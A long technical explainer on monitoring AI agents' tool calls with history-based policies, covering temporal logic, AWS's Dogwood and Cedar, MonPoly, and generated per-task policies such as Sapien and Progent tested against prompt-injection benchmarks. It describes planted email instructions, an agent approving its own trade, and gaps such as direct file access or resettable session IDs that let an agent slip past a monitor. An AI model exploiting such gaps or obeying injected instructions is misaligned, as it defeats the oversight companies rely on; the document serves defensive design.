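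A summary may leave out information that a later rule depends on. Suppose that on Tuesday the company bans payments to any supplier whose bank details the assistant has changed that week. If Monday's summary didn't include changes to bank details, the monitor can't apply the ban to suppliers whose details changed on Monday. With a full log, it could replay Monday's events and work out the missing state.

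AWS ends open sessions whenever someone adds or changes a temporal policy, so that old history isn't mixed with new rules. The next session starts with an empty history, so it has no record of a confidential ledger that the agent read earlier and may still have in its context.

It therefore makes sense to keep the summary for decisions and the log for replays and audits. The log holds the same sensitive data that the policy protects. Kaptein and colleagues suggest separating the record of decisions, which auditors can read, from the contents of each step, which only incident investigators can open.

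### Naming resources

One file may have a path, a shortcut, a web link and an ID on a shared drive. If the monitor treats these as four files, an agent banned from sending one can still send the file using the other three. Similarly, if the monitor treats an account with two names as two accounts, a limit of three refunds per account becomes six. If it instead gives two resources the same name, a ban or an approval meant for one also applies to the other.

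*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes three levels at which a system can remember an approval: the tool, the exact resource, or a wider scope that contains the resource. An action goes ahead without a new prompt if earlier approvals cover everything it needs. If the finance assistant gets approval to pay invoice 1042, a tool-level record would cover every later payment, and a supplier-level record would cover all of that supplier's invoices. Only a record for the exact invoice fits the company's rule.

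The safest name for a resource is the identifier the underlying system assigns, such as an account number or a drive's file ID. The tool should look up this identifier when it acts, because an agent could point a shortcut at a different file after the monitor has checked it. In AWS's temporal policies, "resource" means the gateway the calls pass through, so a rule about a particular account has to compare the account numbers in the arguments or results.

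### When a result is unknown

Suppose the assistant has spent $2,000 and a payment of $2,500 times out, so the bank may or may not have moved the money. If the monitor counts the payment as failed, it will allow another one of $2,500, and the real total could reach $7,000. If it counts the payment as made, spending stays within the cap, but $2,500 of the budget may remain unavailable until someone checks with the bank.

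A general way to handle an unknown result is to track every state it leaves possible and allow a request only if the invariant would hold in all of them. An invoice then counts as unapproved until its approval arrives, and a credential that the assistant has tried to delete counts as still existing until the deletion is confirmed.

AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before making a request that depends on it. If an agent doesn't wait and requests a payment before the approval is on record, the monitor refuses, which is inconvenient but safe. Bans need more care. Suppose the agent starts a command that copies a confidential ledger into report.csv, then uploads report.csv before the command has returned. A monitor that checks only responses would allow the upload. The monitor should mark the file as confidential as soon as it allows the copy, and remove the mark only if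 it can confirm that the copy failed.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A narrow tool's arguments describe the action well. If the payment tool takes a supplier and an amount, the bank will pay that supplier that amount, regardless of why the model made the call. This doesn't hold for arguments that state facts about the world, such as the order date in AWS's refund rule.

A shell command such as `python tidy.py` names a program but doesn't show what it will do. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that about seven processes appear at the operating system's kernel level for every action in an agent's own log. The figure comes from Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, and the article doesn't explain how Sysdig measured it.

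Where possible, a team can replace the shell with a few narrow tools. It can also run scripts in an environment that checks each operation. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes one such environment, Rex. Scripts in Rex can reach the computer only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar policy before running it. In the demonstration, a script tries to write a file and read it back under a policy that permits only opening and reading, and Rex refuses the write. Cedar keeps no record of earlier operations, so a trajectory monitor would still have to collect them as events and keep the state itself.

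If the team can do neither, the monitor has to treat the command as having done everything the shell could do. If the shell runs in a sandbox that can read the ledgers and write to a work folder but has no network access, the monitor should set `exposed` to true after every command and treat every file in the work folder as confidential. Neither step would be necessary if the team had kept the ledgers and all other confidential data out of the sandbox.

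### Making the record trustworthy

A monitor with a false history makes wrong decisions even if its rules are correct. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's developers require authenticated events, trusted timestamps, consistent names and durable storage, among other things.

Authentication matters most for approvals. In the AWS walkthrough, the rule accepts an approval for a large trade if the input to the approval tool contains the status "approved". The agent supplies that input, so it could approve its own trade unless the tool waits for a person before it responds. In AWS's retail bank example, the rule instead reads the approval from the tool's output, which the agent doesn't write.

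The monitor should timestamp events with its own clock. If the agent's computer timestamped an identity check and its clock was ahead of the monitor's, the check could still look recent after it had expired. Tool names have to stay the same because a rule that counts calls to `pay_supplier` will miss every payment after someone renames the tool.

If the monitor keeps its state only in memory, a restart sets `spent` to zero and the assistant can spend another $5,000. Kaptein and colleagues think that where regulators require the policy's guarantees, the only acceptable default is to block all actions while the monitor is unavailable.

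One customer's history must never reach another customer. A mix-up would expose private data and could let an approval at one company authorize a payment at another. Sessions are also a weak point within a single company. In AWS's service, the caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts a new history, so the harness should set the ID and the agent should have no way to change it.

Tool-call histories contain sensitive data, so a company will want to delete them after a while. But a rule that is checked against the history can't take deleted events into account. AWS deletes events after 24 hours. If the monitor worked only from those events, its ban on outside email after a confidential read would lapse a day later, even though it was never lifted. With a running summary, the company can delete the events and keep `exposed`.

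## Writing rules over the history of actions

A team can design a monitor's state by hand, as with the finance assistant's `spent` and `exposed`, but must then write and check update code for every rule. With temporal logic, the team writes only the condition that the history must meet, and a general-purpose monitor determines what to store and how to update it.

### Once and since

A temporal formula is true or false at each position in a trajectory, so its value can change as the agent acts. Two operators cover most rules about the past. "Once *A*" is true if *A* is true now or was true at any earlier position. "*A* since *B*" is true if *B* was true at some position and *A* has been true at every later position, including the present one.

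The finance assistant's ban on outside email after a confidential read shows the difference:

| Event | Once read | No release since read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up an invoice | false | false |
| 2. Read a confidential ledger | true | true |
| 3. Authorized release | true | false |
| 4. Email a supplier | true | false |
| 5. Read the ledger again | true | true |

"Once read" stays true forever, so a ban based on it would never end. "No release since read" behaves exactly like the variable `exposed`. The monitor can compute it from one stored bit, because "*A* since *B*" is true now if *B* is true now, or if *A* is true now and "*A* since *B*" was true one step earlier.

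Metric temporal logic adds time windows. "Once[0, 15 min) *A*" means that *A* was true less than 15 minutes ago. A window can also exclude the recent past. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bank customer who may withdraw more than $1,000 only after at least a week free of debt. With time measured in days, the condition is "not going into debt, since[8, ∞), getting out of debt", which means that the customer must have got out of debt at least eight days ago and not gone back into it.

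Most rules also have to connect the details of different events. The finance assistant's approval rule would be useless if approval of any invoice allowed payment of every other one. First-order logic handles this with variables. For every invoice *i*, supplier *v* and amount *a*:

pay(*i*, *v*, *a*) → once[0, 24 h) approve(*i*, *v*, *a*)

The arrow means "only if", and each letter stands for the same value on both sides, so the payment must match the approval on all three values. Temporal logic with both time windows and variables is called metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL).

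### A limit on withdrawals

For spending limits, the logic also needs sums. Basin and colleagues add them and use a rule from fraud prevention as their main example: no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 31 days. As a formula, with ◆ for "once" and □ for "always", it is

□ ∀*u* ∀*s*. [SUM*ₐ* *a*. ◆[0,31) withdraw(*u*, *a*)](*s*; *u*) → *s* ≤ 10,000

The formula means that at all times, for every user *u* and every sum *s*, if *s* is the total of the amounts *a* that *u* has withdrawn in the last 31 days, then *s* is at most 10,000. The part in square brackets selects the withdrawals and adds up their amounts. The (*s*; *u*) after it puts the result in *s* and keeps a separate total for each user, like GROUP BY in the database language SQL.

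Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, run a 30-day version of this rule on a short log. The results are the same for 31 days:

| Day | Withdrawals | User's total over 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob $300, Dan $300 | $300 each |
| 20 | Charlie $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice $6,000 | $12,000, a violation |
| 60 | Charlie $9,000 | $9,000 |

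Charlie withdraws $11,000 in all, but his two withdrawals are 40 days apart and never count together.

Applied literally, though, the formula above misses Alice's violation. The logic works with sets, which can't contain the same item twice, so Alice's two withdrawals become a single (Alice, 6000) and the sum is $6,000. The fix is to replace withdraw(*u*, *a*) with withdraw(*u*, *a*) ∧ tp(*i*), where tp(*i*) means that the event is at position *i* in the log. The withdrawals then differ in position, and the sum is $12,000. Two identical withdrawals at the same position would still merge, so a monitor for agents should give every event its own position or ID.

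MonPoly, the tool that Basin and colleagues built for such formulas, searches for values that make the rule false. For this log it prints the day, the position and the pair (12000, Alice), so an investigator can see whose withdrawals broke the rule and by how much. MonPoly only reports violations; to prevent them, a monitor has to evaluate the formula before each withdrawal, with that withdrawal already added to the log. Such a monitor would block Alice's second withdrawal.

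Some formulas are impossible to monitor this way. A monitor can't list every invoice that nobody has approved, because the possible invoice numbers are infinite, but it can check whether someone has approved the invoice in the current request. MonPoly tests each formula for this problem before it starts monitoring.

MonPoly also accepts some rules about the future, such as one requiring a manager to approve a published report within six days. It evaluates such a rule only after it has processed the events for that period. This is acceptable for an audit, but an agent's monitor has to decide whether to allow an action before it happens, so its rules have to be about the past.

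### Updating tables event by event

MonPoly keeps a table of intermediate results for each part of the formula that refers to the past, so it doesn't have to reread the whole log at every request. For "*A* since *B*" with a time window, it stores the rows that satisfied *B*, with their times. When a new event arrives, the monitor drops rows that are too old, removes rows for which *A* no longer holds, and adds any new rows that satisfy *B*.

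For a sum, the monitor can keep a running total for each user, adding each withdrawal when it enters the window and subtracting it when it leaves. On day 30 of the example, Alice's total rises from $6,000 to $12,000. On day 60, the monitor subtracts her first withdrawal, which is 50 days old, but keeps her second, which is 30 days old. It also subtracts Bob's, Dan's and Charlie's withdrawals from day 20. After the monitor adds Charlie's new $9,000 withdrawal, the table contains only Alice with $6,000 and Charlie with $9,000.

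The time each update takes depends on how many events are in the window, and older events no longer affect it. Basin and colleagues measured this on synthetic logs in which 500 users made an average of five withdrawals a day. They compared an extended version of MonPoly with PostgreSQL, a general database, and STREAM, a system for querying live data. The times below are for the 31-day limit on a desktop computer.

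| Length of log | MonPoly | STREAM | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days | 9 s | 8 s | 76 s |
| 2,000 days | 48 s | 14 s | 1,650 s |

When the log became five times longer, MonPoly took about five times as long and PostgreSQL about 22 times as long. MonPoly's memory use stayed under 50 MB. The longer log holds about 5 million withdrawals, so MonPoly processed roughly 100,000 a second. STREAM was faster than MonPoly, but it failed on two of the six fraud rules in the comparison, and its query language has no direct equivalent of "since".

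Speed also depends on the rule. MonPoly needed 395 seconds for a rule that counts unusually large withdrawals, even though that log had only 100 users. Rules without a time window can also increase memory use, because if an approval never expires, the monitor has to store every approved invoice for as long as it runs. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case MonPoly's memory use grows with the length of the log.

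### Dogwood

Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in August 2026, applies these ideas to agents' tool calls. It extends Cedar, so a request is still allowed only if a permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause, which lets a rule include a condition on earlier events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL, and its common operators are macros that stand for longer core formulas.

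AWS documents four main patterns for its managed service:

| Pattern | Meaning | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | a matching event happened in the window | transfer only to an account that the agent looked up in the last hour |
| `since within` | an event happened in the window, and a condition has held ever since | one approval allows one transfer |
| `count` | number of matching events | refuse the fourth transfer in five minutes |
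| `sum` | total of a field over matching events | refuse the transfer that brings the five-minute total to 3,000 |

The open-source library also has `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values, such as the names of the people who approved a payment.

The finance assistant's spending cap shows how closely Dogwood follows the withdrawal formula:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
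when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (p: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice"::request{
           eventResource: resource, input.amount: a } && tp(p)))) == paid
    && paid > 5000
};
```

As in MonPoly, `tp(p)` makes two payments of the same amount count separately. The total includes the payment the agent is requesting. The rule adds up requests because a sum of responses would miss payments still in progress.

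This rule covers any 24-hour period, so it is stricter than the company's calendar-day cap. Windows tied to the clock are on Dogwood's roadmap, according to InfoQ.

### The approval rule

AWS gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only after someone has approved the same sale. The finance assistant's approval rule can take the same form:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
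when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"ApproveInvoice"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.invoice:  context.input.invoice,
      output.supplier: context.input.supplier,
      output.amount:   context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true }
};

permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ApproveInvoice", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 3000 };
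```

Here `context.input` holds the arguments of the current request, and `output` holds what the approval tool returned earlier. The second rule, written in ordinary Cedar, lets the assistant ask a manager to approve invoices up to $3,000. In this example, larger invoices need a different procedure and no other rules apply.

| Time | Request | Decision | Event recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | approve invoice 1042, $400 | allow; the manager says yes | response, approved = true |
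| 9:05 | pay invoice 1042, $400 | allow | response |
| 9:10 | approve invoice 1043, $900 | allow; the manager says no | response, approved = false |
| 9:15 | pay invoice 1043, $900 | refuse | error |
| 9:20 | approve invoice 1044, $4,200 | refuse; over $3,000 | error |
| 9:25 | pay invoice 1044, $4,200 | refuse | error |

At 9:05, the engine searches the session's last 24 hours for an approval response with the same invoice, supplier and amount. It finds the one from 9:00. InfoQ explains that Dogwood passes such an answer to Cedar as a context field, a piece of information attached to the request. With an invented field name, the rule that Cedar evaluates looks roughly like this:

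```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when { context.approved_in_last_24h };
```

The field is true, so Cedar allows the payment. Cedar itself never reads the history.

The two refused payments fail for different reasons. For invoice 1043, the approval tool ran successfully and returned the manager's "no". Without the line `output.approved: true`, the engine would treat that response as an approval. For invoice 1044, the approval request never reached the manager. The service recorded it as an error event, and a condition on a response never matches an error. AWS therefore warns developers to check that their policies allow any earlier action that a rule depends on. If the company had left out the second rule, the assistant couldn't have paid any invoices.

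The approval rule still lets the assistant pay invoice 1042 again at 9:30, since the approval remains in the window. AWS's pattern for single-use approvals prevents this with "since". The temporal condition becomes "no completed payment of this invoice since its approval":

```
!AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice"::response{
   eventResource: resource, input.invoice: context.input.invoice }
since within 24h
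AgentCore::Action::"ApproveInvoice"::response{ ...same fields as before... }
```

The first line has to refer to a response because "since" includes the present position. With `::request`, the new payment would count as a payment made since the approval and would block itself. However, with responses, two payments requested at the same moment can both pass.

### What history-based rules cost

Cedar's analysis tools, one of its main advantages, don't work on temporal conditions. InfoQ gives this as AWS's reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. When AWS chose Cedar, it argued that policies must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and the analysis tools serve that purpose.

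Translating rules about history into context fields can hide conflicts between them. Suppose the company decides that approvals expire after two hours, and later adds a cooling-off rule that forbids payment for four hours after approval. Each rule is reasonable, but together they block every payment, because an approval from the last two hours is also from the last four. Cedar would receive two separate true-or-false fields, one for an approval in the last two hours and one for an approval in the last four. An analysis that didn't include the connection between them would allow the first to be true while the second was false, and would miss the conflict.

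AWS may be restoring some of this analysis. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service that uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules. Greenlight deploys policies to AWS's managed gateway and to Strands Box, which can both enforce Dogwood rules. It is unclear whether the conflict check covers temporal conditions, so teams should still test pairs of rules like these with example histories.

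Evaluation may also be slower. In AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, application developers report that Cedar typically takes less than a millisecond per decision. Dogwood also has to evaluate the history, which can take longer as the log grows. MonPoly's results suggest that the engine can avoid this slowdown for many rules by updating tables as events arrive. AWS's service reports the time spent on each temporal evaluation, so a team can measure the delay in its own long sessions.

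The managed service has further limits, which AWS listed in August 2026 as 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a 24-hour window for each condition. These limits may change. Under the 24-hour limit, an approval given on Friday afternoon can't authorize a payment on Monday, and the 31-day withdrawal rule can't run.

The limit on operators is awkward for long permit rules. Cedar allows a request if any one permit applies, so if a team split "approved and checked for fraud" into two permits, the assistant could pay after either step alone. AWS's example with two required steps joins them in one rule. Forbid rules are easier to divide because each one can block a request on its own.

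People also find the rules hard to read. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Brooker acknowledges this and adds that frontier coding agents already write Dogwood well. A person still has to check that the rules match the company's policy, and can easily miss mistakes such as `::request` in place of `::response`.

### Where Dogwood runs

The open-source release includes a reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language. A team can use it to run a draft rule against made-up histories like the one for invoices 1042 to 1044. AWS advises against using the interpreter to authorize actions in production, where the managed service does this.

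AWS has since released a second engine, the Dogwood Local Engine, for agents that run on a developer's computer. Strands Box, a sandbox in developer preview, uses it to check shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. All four go into one history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads customer data, whether it read the data with a shell command or a Python script.

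However, if a developer uses the sandbox's settings to give the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access and the engine never records it in the history. The ban on web requests would then not apply after the agent read the file. Help Net Security advises developers to keep files that a rule should cover off the direct-access list, so that the agent must use the checked interpreters. Those interpreters add to the code that a team has to trust, and Brooker warns that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy.

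## Writing a policy for one task

The finance assistant's five rules are a standing policy, which the company writes once and applies to every job. A general-purpose assistant is harder to cover this way, because the right rules depend on what the user has asked for. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a payment tool. The agent has to send money when the user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", but the same payment is theft if the user wrote "summarize my inbox". If a standing policy forbids the tool, the agent can't make refunds, but if it permits the tool, the agent could also send money during the inbox task.

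A task-specific policy avoids this problem. A language model writes it for one user request, and the monitor enforces it only while the agent carries out that request. The drawback is that usually nobody reviews the rules the model writes.

### Standing rules and generated rules

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, compared the two approaches on an agent that manages files and email on a Linux computer. They gave it 20 tasks and planted an email asking it to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

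| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 (average of five trials) | Blocked forwarding when the task didn't call for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Standing, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Standing, blocks every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Generated for each task | 12.0 | yes |

The generated policies allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. However, the two standing policies are extremes, and a careful administrator would write one in between. *Contextual Agent Security* therefore shows that generated policies can work, but not that they work better than a good standing policy.

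*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a more refined standing policy, in which developers prepare rules for each application in advance, with variants for different user intentions. Foreseeing those intentions is realistic for the finance assistant, which does a few kinds of job, but much less realistic for a general assistant. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a general assistant's needs become clear only when the user states the task.

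The main argument against generated policies is that models make mistakes that look like valid rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured such mistakes in company access rules that a model wrote in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to deny something, 62.5% were wrong. A typical one set the default answer to "no" but had no rule explicitly denying the action, so it didn't prohibit what it was supposed to. When access was supposed to depend on who owned a resource, 60% of the policies left out that condition. These policies compile, so a syntax check doesn't catch the faults. The figures describe a baseline that the paper's method improves on, and a better prompt might also improve on it.

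People make mistakes too. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model and human labellers decided which permissions an agent needed for 60 tasks. They disagreed on 20 permissions, and a review attributed 10 of those disagreements to human error. Even simple handwritten policies are hard to verify, according to *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025). But a company can correct a standing policy once and benefit on every later task, whereas generating a new policy for every request can introduce new errors each time.

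Reported results can hide this risk if researchers correct the policies first. *Environment Steering* (2026) checked its generated policies by hand and still warns that some may be too strict and others too loose. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports separately on policies that its researchers refined during development, treating them as an upper bound on what generated policies could achieve.

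An organisation can use both kinds of policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against fixed rules written by people, and applies the generated rules only if the fixed ones neither allow nor forbid the call. A fixed ban therefore holds whatever the model writes. The finance company could write its standing rules in Dogwood and add a generated policy for each job. The monitor would refuse any call that failed either check. For "email the auditor this month's totals", the generated policy could rule out payments altogether. If the model mistakenly allowed them, the $5,000 cap would still apply.

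### Keeping untrusted text away from the generator

A generated policy offers little protection if an attacker can influence what it permits. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, therefore generates its policy before the agent starts work, using a language model that receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Instructions hidden in an email can't affect the policy because the model never receives the email.

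The generator first drafts a policy and a rationale. A second call to the same model checks the draft for faults, such as invalid syntax or a missing read-only tool, and produces the final version. No person reviews the result. Sapien then adds the policy to the agent's context so the agent can plan calls that comply with it.

This arrangement protects the policy even if an attacker fully controls the agent. It still depends on the request coming from the user, the tools behaving as documented, and the generator translating the request correctly. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, and Sapien doesn't ask the user to clarify.

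Isolation also keeps useful facts from the generator. Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype, Conseca, gives its generator some context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and folder names. With the addresses, the generator can write a policy that limits an email to one team instead of the whole company. But an attacker could hide instructions in an address or a file name, so adding context makes the generator easier to attack even as it makes the policy more precise.

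### How a Sapien policy works

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls as a regular expression, a notation programmers usually use to search text. A dot between two calls means the second must follow the first, a plus sign means a choice, and an asterisk means any number of repetitions. Two vertical bars join subtasks whose steps can be interleaved in any order.

A policy for the refund request could look like this:

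```
list_transactions@past
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_me_money),
               amount=PREDICATE(amount_received))
```

`@past` stores the result of the lookup in a variable. The generator also writes the two predicates as short Python functions. One checks that the recipient is among last week's senders in `past`, and the other checks that the amount matches a payment from that week. The monitor blocks any payment made before the lookup or to someone who sent nothing that week. It also blocks a second payment, because the pattern contains only one.

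An attacker can't change the predicates, but may have influenced the bank data they read. In the policy above, each predicate checks one argument separately. If an attacker sent the user $5 last week and a customer sent $900, a hijacked agent could "refund" $900 to the attacker, since that recipient and that amount both appear in the list. A refund tool that took a transaction ID instead of a recipient and an amount would prevent this.

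Some requests don't reveal what the agent will need to do. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the generator can only specify the first step:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

The `defer` part leaves a gap in the policy. After the agent fetches the page, Sapien sends the page's text to the policy generator as a new instruction and inserts the resulting rules into the gap. The user has explicitly delegated the task to that page, so its text can add rules even though this seems to break the isolation. An attacker who can edit the page can add a malicious task to the list without using prompt injection. The damage is still limited because text from any other page or email can't add permissions.

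Other conditions depend on meaning. If the user asks the agent to summarise notes.md and email the summary to Alice, code can check the recipient but not whether the email is a faithful summary. A predicate can ask a model to judge that, showing it only the notes and the proposed email. An attacker may be able to fool this model with text in the notes, but the policy still permits only one email, and only to Alice.

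### Tracking two possible histories

One of Tiffany and colleagues' examples has two subtasks: forward Acme's invoice to accounting, and reply to Bob's question. Each begins with an inbox search. In simplified form, the policy is:

```
   (search_emails@inv . forward_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice)))
|| (search_emails@bob . reply_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_bobs_question)))
```

Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton that records the progress of each subtask. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, because an agent might look for the invoice by typing "Acme" or "invoice". The agent's first search could therefore belong to either subtask, so the monitor keeps both possibilities. Each possibility is a configuration, which consists of a position in the automaton and the values of the variables.

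| Call | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | `inv` = search 1 | `bob` = search 1 |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | `inv` = search 1, `bob` = search 2 | `inv` = search 2, `bob` = search 1 |
| 3. Forward email 9 | discarded, because search 1 didn't return the invoice | invoice subtask complete |
| 4. Reply to email 7 | | both subtasks complete |

After the second search, both configurations are at the same position in the automaton, but their variables are swapped. An ordinary automaton records only the position, so it would merge them. Sapien has to keep both because only configuration B permits the agent to forward email 9. If the monitor had assigned the first search to the invoice subtask and dropped the alternative, it would have refused a legitimate call.

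The monitor allows a call if at least one configuration permits it. It has an exact record of the agent's calls, so one way of matching them to the policy is enough to show that they comply. A payment that has timed out needs the opposite rule, that every configuration must permit the call, because the payment may or may not have gone through.

The example also shows how a policy can be too strict. Each subtask includes one search, so if the search for "Acme" found nothing, the monitor would block a third attempt. An asterisk after the search would allow more searches.

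### How many attacks the policies ruled out

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking, which they paired with attackers' goals to make 949 attack instances. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications, and they wrote 212 attack instances that target the tools and data each task needs. To save money, they ran the full Toolathlon set only with Gemini 3.8 Flash and ran the other three models on 20 of its tasks, with 40 attacks.

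For comparison, the same models wrote a tool allowlist for each task. An allowlist permits or forbids each tool for the whole task, regardless of its arguments or any earlier calls. The table gives the share of attacks that each type of policy ruled out.

| Model | AgentDojo: allowlist | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon, 20 tasks: allowlist | Toolathlon, 20 tasks: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
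| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. When an attack uses the same tools as the task, the order of calls and their arguments matter much more.

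An attack is "ruled out" if the policy permits no sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal, even if the attacker controls the agent completely. The researchers also assumed that every model query inside a predicate returned the answer the attacker wanted, and that any gap filled from attacker-controlled text permitted everything. They trusted only the model calls that generated the initial policy or filled gaps from clean text. Under these assumptions, an agent with no policy stops 0% of attacks. A real model often ignores injected instructions, so the percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

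One weakness of these figures is that they depend partly on the researchers' judgement. An automatic check counted an attack as ruled out if the policy completely forbade a tool that the attack needed. Two other checks, a replay of a known attack and a search by an adversarial agent, could only show that an attack was possible. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. Many of the cases where Sapien beats the allowlist involve tools that the task itself needs, so they must depend on this judgement. The tests also blocked a tool that runs arbitrary Python and required Sapien to restrict shell commands, so the results don't cover agents with unrestricted code execution.

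Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was allowed to write. The other 16% on Toolathlon came from policies that were looser than necessary, such as those that named the folder where the agent could write but not the file. On AgentDojo, most of the rest came from unrestricted reading, which let an attacker send the agent to a chosen web page.

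### Blocked work and delays

Sapien completed one to five fewer AgentDojo tasks than an agent with no policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon set, its success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's, and on the smaller set it completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45. The allowlist lost at most two tasks on AgentDojo but did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, partly because it must either allow a sensitive tool with any arguments or forbid it entirely. In one task, a to-do list included sending an email reply, but the allowlist had already forbidden email. Sapien had left that part of its policy open, and after reading the list it allowed an email to the sender only.

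Most of the valid calls that failed did so because the policy relied on a wrong assumption about data the generator couldn't access. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment.

When the monitor refuses a call, it tells the agent which predicate failed. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

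The larger cost is time:

| | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (Gemini 3.8 Flash): writing the policy | none | 28 s | 148 s |
| Toolathlon (Gemini 3.8 Flash): whole task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| AgentDojo (four models): writing the policy | none | 18–23 s | 43–100 s |
| AgentDojo (four models): whole task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |

Filling a gap takes another 74 to 196 seconds, while a check that doesn't involve a model takes less than a millisecond. The policy also seems to help the agent stay on task. In Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed about 20% fewer turns with it. Sapien is therefore easier to justify for long tasks than for quick ones, where writing the policy takes about two thirds of the total time. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests and letting the agent start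 as soon as the first part of its policy is ready.

### Progent's rules for single calls

Progent also generates a policy from the user's request, but its rules apply to one tool call at a time. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent works, a model rewrites the rules to account for new information.

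In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to her on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools to read email, look up her Slack name and send Slack messages. After the agent finds that her Slack name is "alice", the model limits Slack messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com, which may trick the model into proposing a rule that allows this.

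Before any change takes effect, a solver compares the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Limiting Slack messages to alice meets this condition, but adding a tool that sends email doesn't, so someone must approve that change. An attacker can trick the model into proposing a new permission, but the permission won't take effect without approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

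With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Without any updates, the initial policy cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%, although a busy user might review less carefully. These rates count attacks that succeeded against a working model, so they can't be compared with Sapien's.

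The main difference between the systems is where they keep the history. Sapien keeps it in the position in the automaton, which changes after each call. In Progent, the history affects decisions only if the model changes the rules. A rule that allows a message to alice therefore allows the same message ten times, unless an update removes the rule. Shi and colleagues treat sending an email as an action that normally needs no update, so the permission would usually remain. However, Progent can adapt when any result reveals a new need, whereas Sapien can add permissions only at gaps that its generator planned.

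### When the user changes the instruction

Users also change their minds partway through a task. Sapien's policy covers a single request, so the simplest response is to generate a new policy. But if the new policy starts with an empty history, an agent that has already paid a refund could pay it again. Keeping the old policy is also unsafe, because it may permit something the user no longer wants.

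*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the user's instructions as a graph so that a change affects only the parts that depend on it. The graph contains what the user has authorized, facts from trusted sources such as a fare quote, and values derived from them. Each item has a version number, and links show which items depend on which.

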